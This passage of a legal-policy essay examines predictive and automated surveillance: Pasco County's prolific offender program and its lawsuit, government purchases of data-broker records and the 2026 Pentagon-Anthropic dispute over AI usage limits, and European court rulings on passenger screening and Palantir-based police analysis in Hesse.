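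Scholars such as Brennan-Marquez worry about accurate scores that nobody can explain. Here anyone with the manual could explain the score, but the score did little to justify what followed. The office acknowledged in the manual that past behavior "may or may not predict future behavior", but also described a prolific offender as someone unlikely to reform.

The manual also described how to identify schoolchildren at risk of becoming offenders. Analysts combined grades and attendance from the school board with the sheriff's records and a state child-welfare database. A single D was enough to rate a student "at risk" on the educational measures, and having been the victim of a personal crime counted against a child on the criminal measures.

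Deputies had to visit every active prolific offender in person at least once a quarter. They had to hand out a card listing community services and explain that the alternative to stopping crime was "relentless pursuit, arrest, and prosecution". They also had to arrest listed people for any crime they committed. This could keep people on the list, because deputies would arrest them for things that might be overlooked in someone else, and each arrest added at least a point.

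In *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, the Tampa Bay Times counted more than 12,000 checks and about 200 addresses that deputies had visited more than ten times. The sheriff's office replied that only seven people had complained of being cited or threatened with citations, or 0.06 percent of the checks. That comparison is misleading because it divides people by visits, and because the reporters had interviewed only 24 families. Lawyers for the residents later found an email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

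The sheriff's office credited the program with a 35.6 percent fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019. The *Times* found that property crime had fallen at similar rates across the eight largest police agencies in the Tampa Bay area. The office replied that neighboring agencies used the same philosophy, but only one of the five the newspaper contacted said it identified prolific offenders and sometimes checked on them. The program may have prevented some burglaries, but the countywide figures cannot show whether it did.

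### Taylor v. Nocco

In March 2021, Heilman, two other parents of listed children (Darlene Deegan and Robert Jones), and Dalanea Taylor, who had been on the list herself, sued Sheriff Chris Nocco. The Institute for Justice represented them. Because they sued him in his official capacity under Section 1983, they had to prove that a policy or custom of his office had violated their rights.

In *Defendant Sheriff Nocco's Second Amended Motion for Summary Judgment on All Claims* (2023), Nocco's lawyers separated the list from the visits. The office had written rules for compiling the list, but the lawyers stressed that no written policy told deputies how to behave at the door. They argued that if a visit had gone too far, the residents had to show a settled pattern of similar unconstitutional visits. They also argued that parents could not contest their children's place on the list.

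On August 28, 2024, Judge Steven Merryday of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed with a magistrate judge that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face (*Order*, 2024). Under *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), a police officer, like any visitor, may walk up to the front door and knock but must leave if nobody wants to talk. Merryday held that officers need only a legitimate police purpose for this, not reasonable suspicion. He left for trial whether Pasco's deputies had stayed within those limits, which depended on how often they came, at what hours, what they did and whether residents felt free to send them away.

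He also left for trial the parents' claim that the visits and citations had interfered with their family relationships, which the First Amendment protects. A deputy had told Heilman that if people in her house were committing crimes, his orders were to enforce "every single violation" against them. But deputies had often come in response to calls about crimes within the family, and Deegan had once called to report her own son.

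The residents' procedural due process claim came closest to testing the list itself. Procedural due process is the right to notice and a hearing before the government takes away someone's liberty, and the residents argued that being listed amounted to probation without a conviction. Merryday found that the parties disagreed about what deputies had told the families, and thought it too early to decide what notice, if any, the Constitution required.

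### What the sheriff admitted

The parties settled in December 2024, just before trial. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), Nocco's office accepted a statement that deputies had carried out checks, including at night, that exceeded a visitor's implied permission to knock. It also accepted that the checks had "directly and substantially" interfered with the residents' family relationships and had interfered with their liberty. The residents received $105,000. The office said it had ended the program and promised not to start a substantially similar one, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement.

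Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, announced for the Institute for Justice that the sheriff had admitted violating the Constitution, which goes somewhat further than the agreement does. The sheriff conceded facts that would probably amount to violations, particularly on the night visits, but the agreement also states that he "denies liability" and that it is a compromise of disputed claims. All three concessions concern checks at the plaintiffs' homes, not the scoring or listing of anyone.

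A settlement sets no precedent because it is a contract between the parties, and no judge decides whether their account of the law is right. A family in another county could cite the Pasco settlement to show what went wrong there, but could not enforce it or require a court to follow it. Merryday's earlier ruling does not bind other judges either, and it favored the sheriff on the written policies.

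In January 2023, while the case was pending, the office replaced the list with a program for "focused offenders" that uses no objective scoring but still allows checks. According to Nocco's lawyers, deputies must first have reasonable suspicion that the person committed a particular crime under investigation. If the office follows that rule, it has adopted a predicate requirement that no court had imposed.

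### Why a score alone is hard to challenge

Scoring someone from police files does not involve a stop, and under the traditional view of data analysis it is not a search. A person who objects only to the score therefore has no obvious claim under the Fourth Amendment. Other parts of the Constitution offer little more protection. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Louisville, Kentucky, gave merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man whose shoplifting charge had not led to a conviction. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not deprive him of liberty, so he had no right to a hearing. A score that stays inside a police database harms a person's reputation less than such a flyer does.

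The Pasco residents also claimed that the program violated the Equal Protection Clause. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, Merryday dismissed that claim in 2022 because people on the list were not a group that the clause specially protects and had no fundamental right "to be free from arrest".

Many people also never learn that police have scored them. Jones swore that he did not know about Pasco's program until 2020, although a deputy had warned him about his son's crimes in 2015. The State Appellate Defender Office's *Pasco County Sheriff Initiates Prolific Offender Program* reports that Pasco at some point sent letters telling people they had been "selected to participate in a Prolific Offender Program". A letter tells the recipient about the designation but gives him no legal ground for contesting it.

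Even people who know they were listed can lose their chance to sue once they are removed. Nocco argued that the case was moot because he had ended the program and the office no longer listed any of the plaintiffs or their children. Merryday let the request for a court order continue, citing *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court refused to dismiss a man's challenge to the no-fly list just because the government had removed him from it. That helps people who worry about being listed again, but the no-fly list itself stops people from boarding planes, whereas a high score in Chicago or Pasco had no effect until an officer or prosecutor acted on it.

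### Scoring in 2025 and 2026

There is little public evidence that American police departments still gave residents numerical crime scores in 2025 or 2026. In the closest documented practice, the Border Patrol's targeting teams name people to local police. It is not publicly known whether software ranks those people or an analyst picks them.

The best argument for person-based scoring is that a few people commit much of the crime. According to Pasco's manual, about 6 percent of criminals commit 60 percent of crimes. If a department can identify those people, it can concentrate on them and leave everyone else alone. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that a spokeswoman for the sheriff told a Florida news outlet in 2022 that the program connected past offenders with help. The sheriff's office also argued that its formula avoided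 bias because it ignored race and gender and counted only criminal history.

The argument about concentration is sound for crimes already committed, but police need to know who will offend next. The argument about bias is weaker, because an arrest record partly reflects where officers patrol and whom they choose to arrest. Chicago's scores had the same demographic breakdown as its arrests.

A list built from bank records or travel would depend less on past arrests, but it could include people who have never had contact with the police, such as the home-care worker. The European Union bans some predictions of this kind, but Congress has passed no comparable law. Under the reasoning in *Taylor v. Nocco*, officers could visit her because of such a list without reasonable suspicion, as long as they had a legitimate police purpose, knocked at a reasonable hour and left when she asked.

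## Bought data and AI analysis: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (2026)

An agency that wants to look for odd travel or browsing can buy records from data brokers instead of running its own cameras or serving a demand on Google. Data brokers are companies that gather personal information from many sources and sell it. In early 2026, a disagreement over what AI may do with such records helped end negotiations between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude.

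### From a weather app to a military database

ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing in which two civil liberties groups support Anthropic, gives examples of the trade in location data. X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app. The apps sent X-Mode the phone locations they recorded, and X-Mode sold the data to military customers. U.S. Special Operations Command bought access to another product, Locate X, which lets users draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it and follow a phone to the other places it has been. Detectives did much the same in *Chatrie*, but they needed Google's cooperation and a magistrate's signature.

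The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American data in a separate database, which its staff could search with internal approval. The DIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other parts of the military have also bought "netflow" records, which log internet traffic and can reveal the sites a person visits. Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection have bought phone locations in bulk. Criminal Legal News' *The Constitution for Sale* reports that the FBI has confirmed it is buying data from brokers again.

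Bought location records often come without names, but a phone that spends every night at one house probably belongs to someone who lives there. The ACLU and CDT warn that AI can match names to thousands of phones at a time, faster than any analyst. Such data would reveal more about the home-care worker than the plate readings do. Her phone stays with her at the rehabilitation clinic, so an app could record her location during the ninety minutes that the cameras miss.

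### The legal case for buying

The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main federal statute on stored digital records, requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain data. But it covers demands on phone, email and cloud companies, and most data brokers don't fall into those categories. The Pentagon also says its purchases fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs spying inside the United States.

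The remaining question is whether the Fourth Amendment restricts the purchases. A panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US spy agencies, examined them in a January 27, 2022 report. As the ACLU and CDT summarize it, the panel described three theories under which *Carpenter* might not apply. Some purchases might differ from *Carpenter* in relevant ways, intelligence work might count as a "special need" that excuses the lack of a warrant, or the seller might have the authority to consent to the sale, at least if the person the data describes is not present and objecting.

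The consent theory goes too far, because people whose phones appear in a broker's files are never present at the sale and rarely know about it. The special-need theory is more plausible for catching foreign spies than for finding criminals. Under *Edmond*, an agency that bought data to look for drug couriers could not easily claim a special need, because looking for drug couriers is ordinary crime control.

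The panel was uneasy about the practice. It wrote that the government "would never have been permitted to compel billions of people" to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones had had the same effect. It also recognized that officials could misuse the data to pry into private lives. According to a policy paper by the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, the panel warned that nobody in the intelligence agencies knew exactly what data the agencies had bought or how they were using it.

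In December 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Ronald Moultrie, confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden that defense intelligence offices buy location data from phones in the United States. The offices maintain that *Carpenter* does not require a court order for commercial data. In 2024 the Director's office told agencies to gather as little sensitive personal data as "feasible", but only as far as their mission or administrative needs allow. Each agency judges its own needs, so the rule would not stop a purchase that the agency considers useful.

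### What Anthropic refused to permit

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed, drawing on emails and sworn statements. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

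Anthropic told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI had made possible. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a legal category meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

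Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that, to the extent such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI. His example was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

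Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as replying that the department asked only to use the model "for all lawful purposes". Under Secretary Emil Michael added that mass domestic surveillance was already unlawful, so the department would never engage in it. Hegseth responded by accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

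If Michael was right about the law, a clause against mass surveillance should have restricted the Pentagon little. Hegseth's objection is harder to dismiss, because whoever writes a restriction has some say in what it means. Michael later testified in a written declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits.

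On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27 on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach or alter Claude once the military has installed it. She also noted that Michael wrote a memo on March 2 calling the company a "hostile party", then emailed Amodei two days later about contract language and said "we are very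 close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

Thayer (2026) objected in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

On September 25, in the case under the other law, the federal appeals court in Washington took a view closer to Thayer's and upheld the Pentagon's action by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Claude in defense work. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear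 the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier. Neither will settle whether it may run AI over records it has bought.

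### Anthropic's argument and the mosaic theory

Amodei argued that powerful AI can automatically assemble "scattered, individually innocuous" records into a full portrait of anyone, and can do this for huge numbers of people at once. Judge Ginsburg reasoned similarly about Jones's month of movements in *Maynard*. But Ginsburg concluded that the Fourth Amendment already protected the whole month, whereas Amodei assumed that buying and assembling the data might well be legal, so he wanted a contract to forbid it.

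Amodei's argument also covers more kinds of records than *Maynard*, in which police used one tracker on one car. His example combines movements, browsing and associations. In his 2012 criticism of the mosaic theory, Kerr questioned how to add up different sources, which a general-purpose AI model ordinarily combines.

The largest difference is that Anthropic's restriction was about "mass" surveillance, meaning surveillance of many people, while the mosaic theory protects one person from a government that learns too much about him. If analysts used Claude to compile a complete dossier on a single American, they might well create a mosaic without conducting mass surveillance. A program that checked a few location points for each of a million drivers would conduct mass surveillance without creating a mosaic. Software flagged the home-care worker in this second way, so Anthropic's restriction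 would suit her case better than the mosaic theory does.

Amodei's statement does not say how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass", so it is unclear where the restriction begins. The restriction may also leave out a good deal of surveillance. The ACLU and CDT, though they support the company, cite a report that Anthropic did not object to the use of its models on information collected under FISA, which can include Americans' communications.

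### Whether "lawful uses" is protection enough

Suppose a military office buys a month of phone locations from a border region and asks a model to list the people whose travel looks unusual. The Stored Communications Act does not apply, because the seller is a broker. The Pentagon says FISA doesn't cover the purchase either. Its 2016 intelligence manual allows staff to collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe it necessary for one of the department's functions, and it counts anything on sale to the public as publicly available. On the Pentagon's reading, the scan could well be lawful, and if so, a contract that allowed all lawful uses would permit it. Other rules, such as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in civilian law enforcement, would limit how soldiers could use the list more than how they made it.

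A contract that refers only to the law also leaves the government to interpret the law, often in secret. For nearly a decade the NSA collected records of virtually every American phone call under a statute that covered only records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The public learned of this interpretation from Edward Snowden's leaks.

The best argument for a lawful-uses clause is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company, and that limits on surveillance should not vary with the military's choice of supplier. These are good reasons for Congress to write the limits, but they don't mean the existing limits are adequate.

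OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the terms, which originally allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this wording did not prevent the use of data bought from brokers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, acknowledged that the wording left legitimate questions about new ways AI could enable "legal surveillance". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

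On March 2 the parties added a clause that, "consistent with applicable laws", bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban includes deliberate tracking or monitoring through "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

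The clause addresses Amodei's example, so it is a real improvement. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) identifies several ways around it. The military could buy a worldwide dataset to track foreigners and collect Americans' data along with it, without "intentionally" monitoring Americans. Special Operations Command bought data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, and if only one user in a hundred was American, that purchase covered nearly a million Americans. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, so officials might argue that searching a database they already own isn't surveillance. The same gap between collection and analysis is a problem in the Fourth Amendment cases.

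Laperruque also asks why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic. One possible answer is that the clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws," which an official could read to mean that it forbids only what the law already forbids.

OpenAI can monitor military use of its models more closely than Anthropic could under its old arrangement. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it could not check whether its limits were followed. OpenAI runs its models on its own cloud systems, with software that checks for forbidden uses and security-cleared staff who work alongside the government. These checks would catch an open request to track a named American, but they might miss a table of coordinates with no sign of whose phones produced it. OpenAI also says its contract is tied to surveillance law as it stands today, so a later weakening of the law would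 not loosen the terms, but today's law already permits the data purchases.

If the Pentagon broke the agreement, OpenAI could end it. The people in the data are not parties to the contract and would probably never find out about the breach.

### Whether *Chatrie* reaches purchases

Laperruque wrote in March 2026 that no independent court had ruled on whether agencies may buy such data. Three months later the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that police conduct a search when they obtain even two hours of a phone's location history. Police in that case had served a warrant on Google, so it is still arguable whether the ruling covers data that a company sells willingly.

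On the broader reading, *Chatrie* also applies when the government buys the data. Justice Kagan relied on how much the records reveal and on the fact that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary phone features. Both points hold whether the government buys the data or orders a company to hand it over. Her broad language about accessing a phone's past locations would also cover a purchase. If purchases were exempt, police could avoid *Chatrie* by buying a suspect's location history from the developer of his weather app instead of getting it from Google. Justice Gorsuch's property argument may support the same conclusion, since a company that holds a user's data may have no more right to sell it than a valet has to sell a driver's car. But an app's terms may allow the developer to share the data.

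On the narrower reading, the constitutional problem in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* was the government forcing companies to hand over data. A private company may ordinarily volunteer its records to the police, and a person can hardly expect privacy in records that any customer can buy. The DIA calls *Carpenter* a narrow decision that addresses neither purchases nor national security work. The completeness of the data also matters. Kagan relied on a database that held nearly all of a person's movements, while a broker's records depend on which apps someone uses and how often. A judge could find such incomplete records closer to Norfolk's plate readings.

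The broader reading is more convincing for ordinary criminal investigations, because in practice brokers deal with businesses and governments, and few people expect a stranger to buy a log of their movements. The narrower reading is stronger for foreign intelligence and for sparse data. *Chatrie* also does little to protect bought browsing records, because Kagan limited her ruling to location.

Few people can bring the question before a judge. According to the ACLU and CDT, the government routinely argues that people who sue over national security surveillance cannot show that it affected them. If that argument fails, the government invokes the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would harm national security. In criminal cases, investigators can hide the data purchase through parallel construction, which means obtaining the same evidence again from another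 source.

### Bills to close the gap

In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act 219 to 199, but it did not become law. In an August 2026 letter, EPIC was still urging Senate committees to advance the bill, which it said would prohibit agencies from buying Americans' sensitive information from brokers. *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, states the principle as a ban on the government buying anything it would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena to obtain.

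Supporters have tried to attach the ban to the renewal of Section 702 of FISA, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. This collection also sweeps in many Americans' messages. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would extend Section 702 for four years and include the purchase ban. In April, Representative Warren Davidson proposed a similar ban as an amendment, according to his office's *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans' Data*. That month the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 without requiring a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026).

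Section 702 then lapsed on June 12. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues under a one-year certification that the surveillance court approved in March. The administration wants Congress to restore the law, perhaps through the annual defense bill, but as of November 18 it was unsettled whether that bill would include it. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) expects that the new Democratic majority would probably reform the program. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are pushing for renewal before that majority takes office. If they succeed, reformers will lose their best opportunity to attach the purchase ban to a law that the intelligence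 agencies badly want.

Representative Thomas Massie introduced a broader bill, the Surveillance Accountability Act, on April 23, and it has made no progress since. According to Congress.wiki's summary, it would require a warrant for most government access to data that third parties hold and let people sue over violations. The White House has proposed nothing similar. Its March 2026 framework for AI legislation asks Congress to override state AI laws and never mentions the Fourth Amendment, as The Regulatory Review points out.

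Critics of a purchase ban can fairly say that it would stop only the U.S. government from buying the records, leaving brokers free to sell them to private investigators and foreign governments. But the government has powers that a private investigator lacks, such as the power to pull a driver over.

How much the ban helps will depend on its wording. The heading of the section on purchases in the Government Surveillance Reform Act mentions only federal law enforcement, which suggests that local police might still be able to buy data. A ban on purchases also would not affect records that a city collects with its own cameras. The home-care worker's license plate could still trigger an alert, but federal agents could not buy her phone's location to add the ninety minutes at the clinic.

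## Automated flagging before European courts: air passengers and police databases

When a defendant in the United States challenges software that flags people, the judge first has to decide whether a search occurred, and the case often ends there. Two European courts have ruled on programs that go through the records of people nobody suspects. In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the screening of air passengers. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in *Automated data analysis* on software that searches police databases. Both courts dealt briefly with whether the software intruded on people's rights and concentrated on how serious the intrusion was and what could justify it.

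### Screening everyone who flies

The Luxembourg case, *Ligue des droits humains*, is named after a Belgian human rights group that challenged an EU directive on passenger name records. Airlines keep these records for each booking, and they include the itinerary and contact details. The directive requires airlines to send them to a government office, the passenger information unit, for every flight between the EU and the rest of the world. Member states may extend this requirement to flights within the EU.

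Before a flight arrives or departs, the unit's software compares every passenger's records with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and tests them against preset criteria, which are rules about how people book and travel. A rule might pick out passengers who pay cash for a long flight and a very short stay, as Andrew Sokolow did. A staff member then reviews each hit by hand and decides whether to pass it to the police or another authority.

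The wanted lists lead police to people they are already looking for. The preset criteria serve the directive's stated aim of identifying people whom nobody suspected before, so they generate new suspicion.

The CJEU found a serious interference with two rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, respect for private life and the protection of personal data. It reasoned that some items in a booking reveal little by themselves, but together they can show a passenger's travel habits, relationships, finances, diet and health. Judge Ginsburg made a similar argument in *Maynard*, where he needed it to establish that police had searched Jones at all. Before the CJEU, it affected only how strong the justification had to be.

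The judges upheld the directive anyway. They let governments screen every passenger on flights into and out of the EU without any suspicion, because exempting some groups or countries would let dangerous travelers avoid the check. But a government may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. It must set a time limit, and a court or independent body must be able to review the decision. Otherwise it may screen only particular routes, travel patterns or airports where specific indications justify it. The same limit applies to other means of transport within the EU, according to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

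American checkpoint law draws a similar line between border control and ordinary drug enforcement. But *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* protects drivers only from being stopped, while the EU Court of Justice's ruling also limits how authorities may use software on travelers' records before stopping anyone.

### Five wrong matches out of six

The CJEU took its error figures from a European Commission review of the directive. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that the software had been wrong about at least five out of six people it identified.

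That looks much better than the 0.9 percent hit rate in the drug courier example, but the two figures measure different things. A passenger whose match was confirmed on review had not necessarily done anything wrong, because the reviewer had only concluded that the authorities should look further. The passenger figure also combines matches from wanted lists with matches from preset criteria, so it does not show how often the criteria alone were right.

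The judges thought that so many false matches could make the system less suitable for its purpose, but not unsuitable, since it had already helped to identify some passengers who posed a risk. This test is easy to meet, because a program that screens everyone who flies will almost certainly find somebody who poses a risk. To compensate, the judges relied on the human reviewers, writing that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on how well the review works.

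EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), from a network of European digital rights groups, criticizes this reliance on manual review and doubts that police databases can be free of discrimination. The error figure partly answers the first criticism, because reviewers rejected five out of six matches and so were not simply approving whatever the software produced. But it doesn't show whether they were right to keep the rest.

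### Conditions for the criteria and the review

A passenger information unit may pass on a match only if human review finds something that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The EU unit needs that suspicion before it gives the police a name, whereas American police need it only when they stop someone. The alert about the home-care worker went straight from the program to a patrol officer without review, so it would have failed this condition however accurate it was.

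The CJEU also required governments to give reviewers clear, objective standards and to keep records of the automated processing and the review. The authorities may not base a decision that significantly affects someone solely on the software's result. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from that result, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

The preset criteria have to be specific enough to target people who might reasonably be suspected. They may describe what people do when they book and travel, but not their race, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. The ban also covers neutrally worded criteria that put a group defined by one of these traits at a particular disadvantage. American equal protection law is narrower because it requires proof of intent to discriminate.

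Units must also take account of circumstances that point toward innocence, much as Ferguson proposed for American police, and must revise the criteria regularly to reduce false matches. The first duty is hard to meet because a booking record rarely shows why someone made a trip, and a government that looked for the reason in other databases would be collecting more information about a person nobody suspects.

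The directive lets passenger information units compare passenger data with "relevant databases", which could include the files of intelligence agencies. The CJEU rejected that reading because governments could then build detailed profiles of people "solely because they intend to travel by air". Units may compare the data only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under an official alert.

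A passenger who wants to challenge a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, although the authorities need not show her the criteria during the administrative procedure. If she goes to court, the judge must be able to examine them, and so must she unless state security is at stake. Alek Schott had to sue a Texas county and recover deleted chat messages to learn much less about his stop. But the right mainly helps people who know that a decision was made against them, and a passenger whom the software flagged and a reviewer cleared will probably never learn of the flag or the review.

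### Why the software may not revise its own criteria

The CJEU ruled out self-learning AI systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review.

The directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria, and a program that adjusts its rules as it runs does not apply criteria that anyone determined beforehand. If nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to check. The passenger also cannot show a judge that the match was discriminatory, so she would lose her right to an effective remedy, which the Charter protects.

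The two reasons do not cover the same systems. Suppose a developer trains a model on old bookings, freezes it and uses it for a year. Its criteria are fixed in advance, so the argument from the directive's wording might allow it. But a frozen model can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning, so the argument about remedies would count against it. Thönnes and Vavoula (Verfassungsblog, 2023) call the scope of the ban debatable. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* interprets the passage as also aimed at self-learning algorithms that develop the criteria, which would cover the frozen model.

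The broader reading better fits the purpose of human review. A reviewer can check whether a passenger paid cash and stayed two days, but cannot check a score produced by thousands of weights. Brennan-Marquez made a similar argument about probable cause, although no American court has adopted it.

*A Directive altered beyond recognition* also stresses how far the judges narrowed the directive to save it. They changed what governments may do but not the text, so an official who reads only the directive will still find the phrase "relevant databases" and no mention of machine learning. The ruling therefore depends on national lawmakers and courts to put its conditions into practice.

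### Palantir's software in Hesse

The German case concerned records that police already held. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, and named its version hessenDATA. The software connects databases that officers previously had to search separately. Hesse passed a law to authorize it in 2018. Hamburg copied most of that law in 2019 but never applied it.

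Hesse's government argued that police were missing signs of serious crime because their databases did not work together. It cited the nationwide murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, where information had failed to reach the people who needed it. By the hearing in December 2022, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 2,000 of these, they were responding to a specific danger, while the other 12,000 or so were precautionary measures to prevent future crimes.

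The platform automatically imported the data in the police case management system, which holds investigation and accident reports along with the names of witnesses, victims and people who file complaints. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in this system was "uninvolved" in the police sense. By that standard, the home-care worker would count as involved if she had once witnessed a traffic accident.

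### Why analyzing the data is a separate intrusion

Under American law, police who lawfully hold a record may generally analyze it as they like. The German Federal Constitutional Court instead applied the right to informational self-determination, which gives people control over how the state uses their personal data and therefore continues to apply after police have collected it.

German law already limited how police could reuse information. They may ordinarily use it only for the task for which they collected it. A new purpose must be weighty enough that police could lawfully collect the data again for it by similarly intrusive methods. For example, police may not freely use information from a phone tap in a murder investigation to investigate minor thefts.

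The judges decided that these rules were not enough for automated analysis, because it can reveal things that were not in any of the original records. Software can link people, places and events, infer relationships and come close to a full profile of someone. The older rules assumed that people would read and compare the files, so the work involved limited what police could learn. The software was bought to remove that limit. Justice Alito made a similar point in *Jones*, but about how police gathered new information about one man.

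The intrusion affects everyone whose data the software uses, including people it never reports to an officer. But the court regarded it as less severe for people whose records don't match if the software finishes the comparison within seconds and police take no further action. This answers, for German law, the question about automated screening that *Chatrie* left open. Everyone screened has a claim, but police may need much less justification for a brief, discarded comparison than for following up on a match.

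### How the data and the method change the rules

How serious the intrusion is depends mainly on what data police may use and what the software may do with it. Looking up a known suspect's name in two police databases is a minor intrusion. The intrusion is more serious if the law lets police add data about witnesses and bystanders, records from seized phones, or material from social networks.

How a search works matters just as much. The Federal Constitutional Court considered a search more intrusive the less it rests on the facts of a particular case. Its most serious examples include software that is given no search term and looks only for statistical oddities, software that rates how dangerous a person is, and self-learning systems that create their own profiles. The court also took into account error rates, the risk of discrimination and the difficulty of checking how the program reached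 its result.

The law must then set conditions to match:

| What the law allows the software to do | What the law must require first |
|---|---|
| Analyze broad data with powerful methods, which can produce profiles or new suspects | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, physical safety, personal liberty or the security of the state |
| Analyze limited data with limited methods, so that the intrusion is less serious | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the protection of a particularly weighty interest |
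| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, or identify only dangerous places | Compliance with the limits on reusing data, including some reason for the analysis |

An identifiable danger can exist before a crime is imminent, but police need specific facts that indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time. The facts must also point to particular people whom police can identify well enough to direct the surveillance mostly at them. General experience of how criminals behave is not enough.

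This test requires police to already know roughly whom they are looking for, so a program designed to discover suspects has trouble meeting it. The officer in the home-care worker's case could not name an incident or a person before the software produced her plate. Under the strictest standard, he could not have run the analysis.

The court wrote that police may use software to search large amounts of personal data for undetected patterns only if they have specific grounds in the individual case or the law restricts the methods. A legislature could therefore authorize a narrow pattern search, for example one that uses only records of people already suspected of serious crimes. If it wants to let police act before any identifiable danger exists, the statute must explicitly rule out self-learning systems.

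### What the German court decided

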